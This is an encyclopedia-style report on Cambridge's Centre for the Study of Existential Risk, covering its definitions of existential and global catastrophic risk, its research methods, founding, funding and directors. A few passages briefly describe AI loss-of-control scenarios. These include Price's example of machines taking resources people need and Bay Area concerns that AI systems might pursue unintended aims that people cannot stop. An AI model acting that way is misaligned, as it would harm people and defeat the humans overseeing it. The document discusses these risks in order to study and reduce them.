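# Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its research agenda

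## What the centre studies and the terms it uses

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre of the University of Cambridge. Its staff study events that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, and look for ways to make them less likely or less harmful. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. Since November 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), alongside two centres that work on artificial intelligence (AI). The political scientist S. M. Amadae has directed CSER since March 2025, according to her ITH biography.

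### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave nearly the same definition in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the centre's funders. In his examples, an asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs might kill everyone, while a nuclear war or extreme climate change might leave survivors on a planet where they would struggle to rebuild civilisation.

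Global catastrophic risk, a wider term, means a risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons is an example of a global catastrophe that is not existential. It could kill tens of millions of people and destroy whole states, but, as Bostrom pointed out, humanity could eventually recover.

The United States Congress draws the line elsewhere. A 2022 law, now in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, confines "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress then ordered an assessment of the wider class, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND wrote a report in response. If Congress had asked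 only about existential risk as it defined the term, the assessors could have left out any pandemic, war or eruption that some people would survive.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, worked through what an extinction-only definition leaves out. She first had to repair the definition itself. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Nor would it be a disaster in itself if humans evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and sentient. The repaired version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It still omits three outcomes that worry researchers about as much:

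- a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns;
- a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery;
- climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

To include such cases, Greaves considered definitions based on how much of the future's value, or of humanity's potential, a catastrophe would destroy. These are harder to apply. People living under a new world dictatorship could not be certain that it would last, so they could not be certain that its arrival was an existential catastrophe. Greaves's answer is to judge an event by the loss one should expect from it given the evidence, not by how history turns out. Such definitions also require a view of what makes the future valuable, and philosophers disagree about that.

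If a nuclear war killed half of humanity, a researcher who cared only about extinction could stop studying it once it was clear that people would survive. A researcher using Bostrom's definition would also need to know whether the survivors could rebuild, which would depend on seed stocks, technical knowledge and political order. For a researcher of global catastrophic risk, the deaths would be reason enough to study the war, even if recovery were certain. CSER's staff work on all of these questions. The centre's stated aim is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", with no condition that the collapse be permanent, so its publications cover failed harvests and fallen empires as well as human extinction.

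### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study ordinary disasters divide a risk into three parts, and many at CSER have taken over the habit. The hazard is the harmful event, exposure is what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily what lies there suffers damage. The researcher Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives the usual formula:

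risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Here the hazard is a probability, exposure is the value of what might be lost, and vulnerability can be read as the share of that value the event would destroy. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding a street in any year, the houses on the street are worth £10 million, and a flood would destroy a fifth of their value. The expected loss is 0.01 × £10 million × 0.2, or £20,000 a year. The town can lower that figure by building a flood wall (less hazard), moving people to higher ground (less exposure), or raising the electrical sockets and tiling the floors (less vulnerability). The last two reduce the expected loss even if nobody can make a flood less likely.

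The same holds for larger disasters. Nobody can yet stop a volcano from erupting, so Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole looked at what lies near volcanoes. They found submarine cables and shipping lanes close to several of them. A moderate eruption there could do worldwide damage because the exposure is so high.

The formula can also show where an argument is vague. Benthall applies it to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The exposure is as large as possible, every human life from some date onwards, but he finds the hazard poorly specified because "AI" covers many different things.

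One weakness of the formula is that it treats the three parts as separate numbers, when one disaster can change the numbers for the next. For example, a pandemic that keeps engineers at home makes a power grid more vulnerable to a storm. Systemic risk is risk that arises from such links between systems. CSER's *Global Systemic Risk* describes three ways in which it builds up: the causes of catastrophe interact, small local shocks set off much larger ones, and slow stresses reduce the world's capacity to absorb shocks. The paper adds that studies of global catastrophic risk have made few connections with studies of systemic risk, and that the latter seldom consider the worst cases.

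### Four clusters of research

Matthijs Maas, then a researcher at CSER, sorted most of the centre's work into four clusters in a talk he published in April 2022. CSER had 28 people at the time.

**AI.** This cluster covers the safety of AI systems, forecasts of their effects, and their governance. Most of this work is part of AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CSER runs with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The programme's members have looked for early warning signs of sudden advances in AI and surveyed the treaties that might already apply to AI. They also built *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to develop advanced AI.

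The centre's biology research covers engineered or accidental disease. Teams led by Luke Kemp ran horizon scans, which are structured searches for emerging issues. A panel of experts usually scores and discusses the candidates. Lalitha Sundaram studied how amateur biologists oversee safety in their own laboratories.

The centre's research on environmental collapse mainly covers climate change and the breakdown of ecosystems, and Maas described the work on volcanoes alongside them. As a practical part of this research, Ellen Quigley advised Cambridge's chief financial officer on moving the university's endowment out of certain investments.

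Maas called research on the field's own methods and ethics "meta" work. It includes schemes for classifying catastrophes, a map of the international institutions that deal with them, and studies of how to talk about extreme risks without frightening people.

Maas specialised in AI governance and estimated that his talk covered less than half of the centre's recent output, so the talk's emphasis on AI does not show how CSER divided its effort. Nuclear weapons had no cluster of their own but came up in AI research, through Shahar Avin's work on the dangers of using machine learning in and around nuclear arsenals. They have since become much more prominent. In May 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae and colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki released a free textbook and course on the subject.

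The centre is one of only a handful that study so many dangers at once, according to Toni Feder (2026) in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, who notes that a focus on one risk is more common. Amadae defended the broad approach to Feder with the example of food. A volcanic eruption, a nuclear winter and climate change can all cause shortages, so a measure that protects the food supply may help against each of them. This argument is strong when different disasters cause harm in the same way, but weaker for dangers that have their own remedy, such as an asteroid that could be deflected.

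### Oxford and the Bay Area

This report compares CSER with two other research communities. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford. According to LessWrong's *Existential risk* entry, Bostrom founded it in 2005, in part to study existential risks. Its researchers helped develop longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. FHI closed in 2024.

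The second community consists of organisations in and around San Francisco that focus on AI, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety. They worry most about loss of control, meaning that AI systems might pursue aims nobody intended and people might be unable to stop them. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley, spoke of a "meaningful risk" that this could happen very soon and be irreversible (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

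### Evidence about events without precedent

Existential risk researchers have no record of past failures to learn from, as engineers do with collapsed bridges. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a very large asteroid impact 65 million years ago and an eruption about 70,000 years ago that he said came close to wiping out humanity, though archaeologists dispute this. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI have no comparable precedent. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so humans will find no human extinction in their history, however dangerous that history was.

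Even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If, for simplicity, each year carries the same independent chance *p* of nuclear war, the probability of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3.6%. A yearly chance of 3.6% would make nuclear war more than 97% likely within a century, while a yearly chance of 0.01% would make it about 1% likely, and the record since 1945 does not rule out either figure.

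Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned near misses in which someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer or operators mistook geese for incoming missiles. Such cases show how a war might start by accident, but they do not show how close it came, since that depends on what the people on duty would have done next.

Lack of precedent can also discourage researchers from studying a risk. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) called the possibility that climate change might lead to worldwide collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored". They proposed studying it indirectly, by examining the mechanisms that could kill very large numbers of people and the weak points through which a climate shock might spread into conflict or financial crisis.

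Most of CSER's work is indirect in this way. The table gives the main methods, with examples that come largely from Maas's talk.

| Method | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | Classifying catastrophes by the systems they would disrupt | A classification can reveal a neglected danger but gives no probability for it. |
| Expert elicitation (a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements) | Horizon scans of bioengineering | Results depend on who sits on the panel, and experts can share a blind spot. |
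| Role-play | *Intelligence Rising* | Players risk nothing real, and they act within rules that the designers chose. |
| Field and case studies | Safety practices in amateur biology laboratories | A few sites may not be typical, and the events on view are far smaller than a global disaster. |
| Legal and policy analysis | A survey of treaties that bear on AI | The text of a rule does not show whether states would obey it in a crisis. |
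| Evidence review | Climate change's contribution to global catastrophe | A review inherits the gaps in the research it covers. |
| Historical data | Past collapses of states and empires | Earlier societies were smaller and less connected than today's, and many left poor records. |
| Surveys | Finnish opinion on defence, in a project that Amadae helped to lead before she joined CSER | Answers measure what people believe or would support, and the danger itself may be quite different. |
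| Ethical argument | Whether people should try to interfere with volcanoes | Conclusions rest on moral premises that no observation can settle. |

Researchers can combine these methods, but agreement between two of them means little if both rest on the same assumption. In *Intelligence Rising*, players advance through a tree of future AI capabilities, which is based on the designers' judgement of what AI will be able to do. If game after game ended in disaster, researchers would learn something about how people behave in that kind of race, but they could not confirm that the real race will follow the tree.

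## The founding, 2012 to 2015

### The three founders

In the summer of 2011 Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a fellow guest at a conference. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a *New York Times* essay, Price (2013) recalled that he already knew the idea but had never met anyone in the software business who took it so seriously. He added that Tallinn was not always so gloomy, and that Price had not yet seen a strong case for odds that bad.

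Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, who was then Master of Trinity College there and a former president of the Royal Society. Rees had written about catastrophic risk in *Our Final Century* (2003), and his work on the subject dealt mostly with biotechnology. His message in those years, as CSER sums it up, was that for the first time in 45 million centuries, one species holds the planet's future in its hands.

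Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), he and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre. Its website went up in June 2012. Tallinn had money and knew people in the technology industry, while Rees had the standing to interest scientists and politicians. Price led the work, though all three kept their other jobs.

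The founders began with a narrower subject than the centre has now. They used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to humanity from human technology. Price argued that asteroids and volcanoes were already comparatively well studied and probably less dangerous. Hebden credits Rees with quickly widening the list from AI to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

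Price argued that AI was worth worrying about because people owe their success as a species to their intelligence, and technology may remove the biological limits that shaped it, such as the size of head that can pass through a birth canal. It could do so by altering human minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better. Critics objected that computers lack something essential to human thought. Price replied that this might not matter, since a machine that could never write philosophy might still control the environment better than people do. An automated furniture factory, for example, could do terrible harm by taking over resources that people need to survive.

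This argument includes neither a date nor a probability. Price concluded only that nobody had good reason to be confident that humanity would come through such a change in reasonable shape, so some preparation made sense. Tallinn compared this preparation to wearing a seat belt. The comparison slightly overstates the case for preparation, because a seat belt is cheap and its benefits are well measured, but in 2013 nobody knew which precautions against advanced AI would work.

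### The announcement of November 2012

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge published *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an article about the "proposed" centre. The title comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, because it could design better machines itself. Price compared humanity's position beside such a machine to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people reshape their habitat, not because people hate them.

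He admitted that some of this sounded like science fiction, and argued that if the risks are real, it is "an additional danger" that for social reasons they stay outside "serious" investigation. Researchers who fear ridicule will avoid the subject, and then nobody will find out how large the danger is or what might reduce it. Cambridge's reputation could make the subject respectable.

The argument is a reason to look into a neglected danger, but not evidence that the danger is large. It would also apply to any far-fetched threat that scientists ignore, so a funder would still need a further reason to choose one threat over another. Price meant his three steps to supply that reason for AI.

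Press coverage did little for the centre's respectability. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader went through 16 news stories and found that eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at FHI in Oxford, wrote in the discussion that the coverage was a deliberate media campaign by CSER, and that the centre had published nothing because it did not yet exist "in a practical sense". It had no employees and was still looking for seed funding.

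The founders chose advisers to protect the subject's reputation. Price told Hebden that they had filled the advisory board with very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Stephen Hawking was the most famous of them.

### Seed money and a manager from Oxford

Soon after the announcement, Price contacted FHI about applying jointly for research funding. FHI already had experience raising money for such work. Its annual budget was about £700,000, more than 80% of it from academic and industry funders, according to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Nick Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he might have judged both centres too leniently.

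Tallinn gave CSER £60,000 to get started. A researcher at FHI cost between £55,000 and £77,000 a year, so the gift would have paid for about one researcher for a year. CSER spent it on part of a manager's time, the founders' travel, a little administration, the website and workshops.

In 2013 the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and give it practical support. Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager while keeping his post in Oxford. Tallinn's gift paid FHI for a share of his time, so FHI could hire part-time staff to cover some of his work. Hebden dates Ó hÉigeartaigh's arrival to November 2012, but Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that month that he had no official role at CSER, so he probably began by helping informally.

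By April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was moving from 30% of his time on CSER to 80%, with the rest at FHI. His *Curriculum Vitae* says he became CSER's executive director in October 2014 and left FHI in April 2015. He also told Beckstead that FHI had helped to make existential risk a legitimate subject, and that the new centre in Cambridge was one result. The differences between Cambridge and Oxford that later became important were hardly visible while the two centres shared a manager and wrote grant applications together.

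Some supporters wondered why the founders did not pay for the centre themselves. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Price and Rees were not rich enough and that Tallinn was also supporting FHI and other organisations. He added that a centre funded by respected academic bodies "probably looks more reputable" than one funded by its own organisers. Seeking academic funding fitted the argument of the 2012 announcement, but it left CSER dependent on reviewers who had never seen an application in this field.

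### The European Research Council bid

In January 2013 CSER and FHI applied to the European Research Council, which funds research for the European Union, for a five-year project, "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Nick Bostrom led the bid with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and on what people owe to later generations. They wanted enough money to launch the centre at full size. In his conversation with Beckstead, Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that the work would cost about £5 million, which would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator.

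The application passed the first two rounds of assessment but failed in the last, around the end of 2013. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that reviewers had ranked it very highly. He thought it had always been unlikely to succeed, because the applicants were asking for a large sum for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn also received high marks but no funding.

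That explanation comes from the applicants, and it combines two possible causes, the size of the request and the strangeness of the field. A later award suggests that strangeness alone did not rule a project out. In August 2015 the same council gave Bostrom €2 million for work at FHI on decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015). The new project was smaller and had a narrower question: what could replace the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm even before the harm is proven. Opinion may have mattered too, since Price told Hebden in 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream within two years. Comparing the two decisions therefore cannot show how much the size of the first request mattered.

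### Living on gifts, 2014

CSER could not begin its research programmes without the European money. Two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, kept its other activities going. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good. Elenowitz ran Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had already worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. CSER planned to spend their gifts over the following year on workshops, lectures, grant applications, media work and building a research network.

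In April 2014 Beckstead recorded a further £24,000 and a promise of £50,000 a year, expected to last three years, without naming the donors. Even with the promised money, CSER needed another £20,000 a year before it could appoint a researcher. Hebden quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh on the "misconception" that a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders.

In February 2014 the three founders gave a public lecture in Cambridge. That September CSER held a one-day workshop in Berlin on extreme technological risks with German policymakers and heads of research networks. According to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, the British Foreign Office's science network took part and then invited some of the participants to its own event on biotechnology.

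CSER began a monthly seminar series in January 2015. The first session covered experiments that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the number of deaths a pandemic might cause. He concluded that a year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths, and told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate was 1,000 times too high. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and co-author of one of the H5N1 studies, replied that the experiments show which mutations matter and how well vaccines would work, which helps governments judge whether to spend millions on preparing for a natural pandemic. CSER still had no researchers of its own to study the question.

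### The first researchers and the Templeton grant

In March 2015 CSER advertised up to four postdoctoral posts (*New research vacancies at CSER*, 2015). The posts were part of a two-year project, "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk", for which the centre had raised £0.8 million from several sources. Applicants could join planned work on ethics, horizon scanning or responsible innovation, or propose something else. CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, an advertisement for the ethics post, divided the centre's agenda into a general method for managing such risks and studies of particular ones, such as AI, virus research and biodiversity loss. That year the centre also helped organise an AI conference in Puerto Rico.

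Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for candidates well beyond the small group of people who already studied existential risk. In a comment on *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (2015), he said he had written to specialist centres in forecasting, security and international relations and asked each for more names. About a third of the ten best applicants came through this search, and he believed that everyone CSER hired was new to existential risk.

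CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, but only Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google, was in place that month. Yang Liu, who worked on decision theory, arrived in October, and Bonnie Wintle, a specialist in horizon scanning, arrived in February 2016.

The larger grant began on 1 October 2015. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the award as $2,744,668, about £1.8 million, for three years ending on 30 September 2018, with Price as director. This was roughly a third of what CSER had hoped to get from Europe. Eighteen months earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead that £1.5 million to £2 million would pay for a director, four postdoctoral researchers and half an administrator's post for three years.

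The plan was to start with a preliminary model of what the study and management of such risks would require, try out parts of it, and revise it in the light of what worked. In *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), CSER advertised for a project manager and for researchers on three questions:

- **Evaluation.** Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses from a decision, weighted by their probability. The researcher would ask how far it can cope with tiny chances of enormous losses, and with harm to people not yet born.
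- **The culture of science.** Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they accept a claim. That guards against false alarms, but it may be the wrong habit when missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false one. This part of the project would examine whether scientific practice needed changing.
- **Responsible innovation.** CSER wanted to know how people who develop powerful technologies could become more alert to risk without giving up on new ideas, and what earlier attempts to govern technology could teach them.

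Bostrom, Dasgupta and the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland advised the project. Price directed it, so at least three of the four leaders of the failed European bid took part in its smaller successor. Templeton expected scientific papers, better practice in reducing risk and a larger community of people aware of the problem. Its page also includes the hope that the work would "substantially reduce" the long-term risk that humanity's own technology would wipe it out. An assessor had no way to measure a change in that risk when the grant ended in 2018, though the papers could be counted.

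By August 2016 CSER had eight researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, explained that its first grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of who led the centre and what it was known for. He expected later grants to bring in more scientists and engineers. The centre was short of managers and administrators because most of its grants did not allow it to hire them.

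## Leadership, funding and reorganisation since 2015

Four people have run CSER since October 2014, one of them twice.

| Head of the centre | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | October 2014 to about the end of 2019 |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director | From about the end of 2019 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director | Until July 2023 |
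| Matthew Connelly | Director | July 2023 to January 2025 |
| S. M. Amadae | Director | Since March 2025 |

CSER announced Rhodes's appointment between September 2019 and February 2020, and the month she stepped down is unclear. Her appointment and Connelly's both came with new funding.

### A separate centre for AI

In December 2015, two months after the first Templeton grant began, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a separate Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER. The award was the largest that CSER's staff helped to win in the early years, and more than five times the size of Templeton's. Price became director of CFI, which had branches at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

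Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described how the two centres would divide work on AI. CSER concentrated on catastrophic risks from AI and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. CFI would keep long-term safety at its core but also cover nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons. CSER continued to work on AI and planned to hire an AI policy researcher the following spring. But Cambridge now had a larger AI centre with funding for a decade, which probably made it easier for CSER to use its own posts for other risks.

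Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the grant's ten-year length was one of the best things about it. It would pay for about ten postdoctoral posts, and researchers could expect to make a career in the field. CFI did not expect its first researchers until April 2017, 16 months after the award, and that delay would have used up almost half of a three-year grant. Three years suits a project with a known end, such as a set of papers, but a centre with ten years can start a line of work, drop it if it fails and try another.

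### Five years of more flexible money

CSER's funding became more secure around the end of 2019. In *Fundraising Success*, directors Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that Trinity College set up to support work at the university. Other donors added matching funds. With other new and renewed grants, this money would support CSER's research from 2019 to 2024, and the directors said the centre was no longer a "start-up".

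Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked nine other donors by name. Three were foundations with wider interests (Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham), and three specialised in existential risk: the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The others were Templeton, the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital and an individual, Luke Ding. The announcement does not show how much CSER depended on any one donor, because they gave no amounts and did not say whose gifts had matched the trust's.

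CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, written in February 2020, describes staff hired with two grants. The funders had approved the subject of each grant before CSER chose the people. Templeton had just agreed to the first, a second programme grant, which Rees directed. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* gives its dates as December 2019 to November 2022. CSER used this grant to hire Lara Mani to study which ways of communicating global risk work, Clarissa Rios Rojas to study public policy, and Catherine Richards to assist Rees part-time. The other grant, on types of advanced AI, paid for the computer scientist John Burden.

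At the same time, CSER was recruiting up to four researchers from any relevant field, with funding until August 2024, to join existing projects or start new ones. CSER did not name the grant behind these posts, though the end date is consistent with the Isaac Newton Trust's five years of funding. Flexible funding like this lets a centre hire a good applicant whose subject it had not planned for. A programme grant makes such hires harder, but the funder knows in advance what research it is paying for.

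### Rhodes and AI:FAR

In the fundraising announcement, CSER also divided its leadership between Rhodes and Ó hÉigeartaigh, making each responsible for work on one of its main technological risks. Rhodes became executive director and would lead a collaboration with the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director and took charge of AI:FAR, the programme that CSER shares with CFI.

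CSER continued to work on subjects other than biosecurity after the division. Rhodes attended a workshop on nuclear disarmament in December 2019 and spoke at a biosecurity briefing in Parliament in January 2020. The papers CSER listed for those months covered subjects as different as the ethics of human extinction and the decline of Rome.

According to the programme's website, researchers at AI: Futures and Responsibility study how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects. They look for measures that would help under many assumptions about how the technology develops, then work with governments and companies to get them adopted.

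AI:FAR also raises its own money. *General support of AI*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's online grants database, records $280,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and lists Jaan Tallinn as the source. If the entry is right, Tallinn was still funding part of the work more than ten years after his first gift to CSER.

### A director's post and Matthew Connelly

CSER advertised for a deputy director in May 2021 (CSER, 2021) and for a new post of director in summer 2022 (CSER, 2022). The director's post was funded for five years, and the centre expected to raise more money to extend it. The director would have to raise funds, design new programmes and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

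The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a grant of $1 million and adds that CSER could not have recruited a director without the institute's support. This claim comes from the donor, but it is plausible because earlier grants had gone mostly to projects, and few project funders will pay the salary of someone who runs the whole centre. If all of the $1 million went on the post, it would provide $200,000 a year for five years.

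Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023. He succeeded Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, who stayed to concentrate on AI governance and safety, according to CSER's announcement. Connelly had directed a research programme on the history of planetary threats from 2009 to 2013 and, according to CSER (2023), had since run History Lab, which uses data science to study state secrecy.

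His plans for Cambridge drew on that work. He said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* that the world was closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cold War. He also argued that secrecy is itself dangerous, because people who want to apply lessons from the early nuclear programme to AI cannot read much of the programme's history. One possible project was to use machine learning on declassified documents to test whether millions of small pieces of information together reveal something that no single document does.

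These were Connelly's own interests, and there is little evidence that the rest of the staff shifted their work towards them. However, another well-known historian, Yuval Harari, joined as a research fellow in March 2024, according to CSER. Connelly probably had a more lasting effect on the centre's position in the university. He took part in the talks that led to an endowed professorship, and CSER prepared its first master's degree while he was director.

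According to CSER, he left in January 2025 to become Columbia's vice dean for AI initiatives. He had spent 18 months in a grant-funded post meant to last at least five years.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

On 21 November 2023 the university brought CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). The philosopher Stephen Cave was its first director. By May 2026 he shared the role with Anna Korhonen, who directs CHIA, according to the institute.

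CRASSH, which had agreed to host CSER in 2013, is part of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. ITH is now part of the same school. The head of CSER sits on ITH's executive management board, according to the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*.

The new arrangement brought together three kinds of AI work. CHIA develops the technology, such as software that helps people with motor disabilities type with their eyes. CFI studies AI's effects on society, including discrimination and well-being, and teaches AI ethics. CSER covers the most extreme outcomes. AI:FAR belongs to both CSER and CFI.

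In practice, AI:FAR's leadership has moved towards CFI. In January 2025 CSER listed both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden as former staff, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was directing AI:FAR from CFI. He still directs it, according to a profile of him by RUSI, the London defence think tank. Shahar Avin, who also works on AI, stayed at CSER. It is unclear whether the creation of ITH caused the move, since the two centres had shared the programme for years and staff could change employer and keep working on the same subject.

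ITH made a clearer difference to teaching. When the institute opened, CFI's master's course in AI ethics was about to enter its fourth year, while CSER had no degree of its own. In September 2024 CSER advertised for two assistant professors to lead a new one-year master's, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* lists their duties as designing the course, doing most of the teaching, publishing research and applying for outside grants. Staff who ran ITH's existing degrees would advise them. CSER also sought a teaching associate, according to the University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*.

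Charlotte Hammer was a research affiliate of CSER in January 2025 and later became assistant professor in global risk and resilience, specialising in health security. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy gives her title on its directory page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. In December 2025 CSER advertised for another assistant professor, either to bring in a new subject or to strengthen an existing one.

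These posts gave CSER staff whose jobs include teaching, but only on fixed-term contracts. The first two contracts were for four years. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered an initial three years. Someone appointed on those terms would take perhaps three groups of students through the course before the money had to be renewed.

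### Amadae and the one-year post

CSER offered Connelly's successor much less security than it had offered him. Its advertisement for the post, *Director (Fixed term)*, which closed in November 2024, offered an initial term of one year. Applicants could work part-time or on secondment from another employer. CSER did not say in the advertisement what had happened to the money for the rest of the original five years.

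CSER explained in the advertisement that the term was short to allow time to make the case for a permanent director, and that the outcome would depend on the success of the new master's degree. Unlike research grants, a degree course gives the university a reason to pay for a director, because it brings in fees every year and has to be kept running for the students already admitted. But CSER did not say how many students, or how much income, would count as success.

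Amadae came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025. She was already a CSER research affiliate and had written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. She was still director in June 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*. Whether the post has become permanent is unclear.

CSER's research on nuclear weapons has gained most from Amadae's arrival. Connelly had worried about these weapons too, but the centre produced its free textbook and course on them under Amadae. She told the University of Cambridge that a generation of arms control experts had "passed on" and that her own generation had to provide the knowledge again. CSER also continued to cover other subjects. For instance, the university's job advertisement *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* was for someone to study the global effects of environmental damage.

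### The Rees Feinberg chair

In 2025 Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur, endowed a professorship at CSER. Feinberg, a friend of Rees, asked for Rees's name to be in the title, so the post became the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization* recounts that Feinberg had discussed the gift with Rees and Connelly, and made it through the university's American fundraising body. He hoped CSER would continue its work and perhaps widen its scope a little.

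A university invests an endowment and spends only the income, so funding for the post need not end on a fixed date. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls Feinberg's gift "multi-million-dollar" without giving a figure. For comparison, an endowment of £4.2 million will cover the whole salary cost of a new Cambridge professor of cancer medicine, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2025).

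If the university draws 4% a year from a £4.2 million endowment, it has £168,000 a year for one professor, and the £4.2 million stays invested. If it spent the same sum as a grant, and each researcher cost £70,000 a year, it could employ 12 researchers for five years, after which nothing would be left. The grant would produce far more research in those five years, but the endowed professor could spend 15 years on a problem, train several generations of students and keep applying for grants after other money had run out. CSER would still have to fund the salaries of everyone who worked with the professor.

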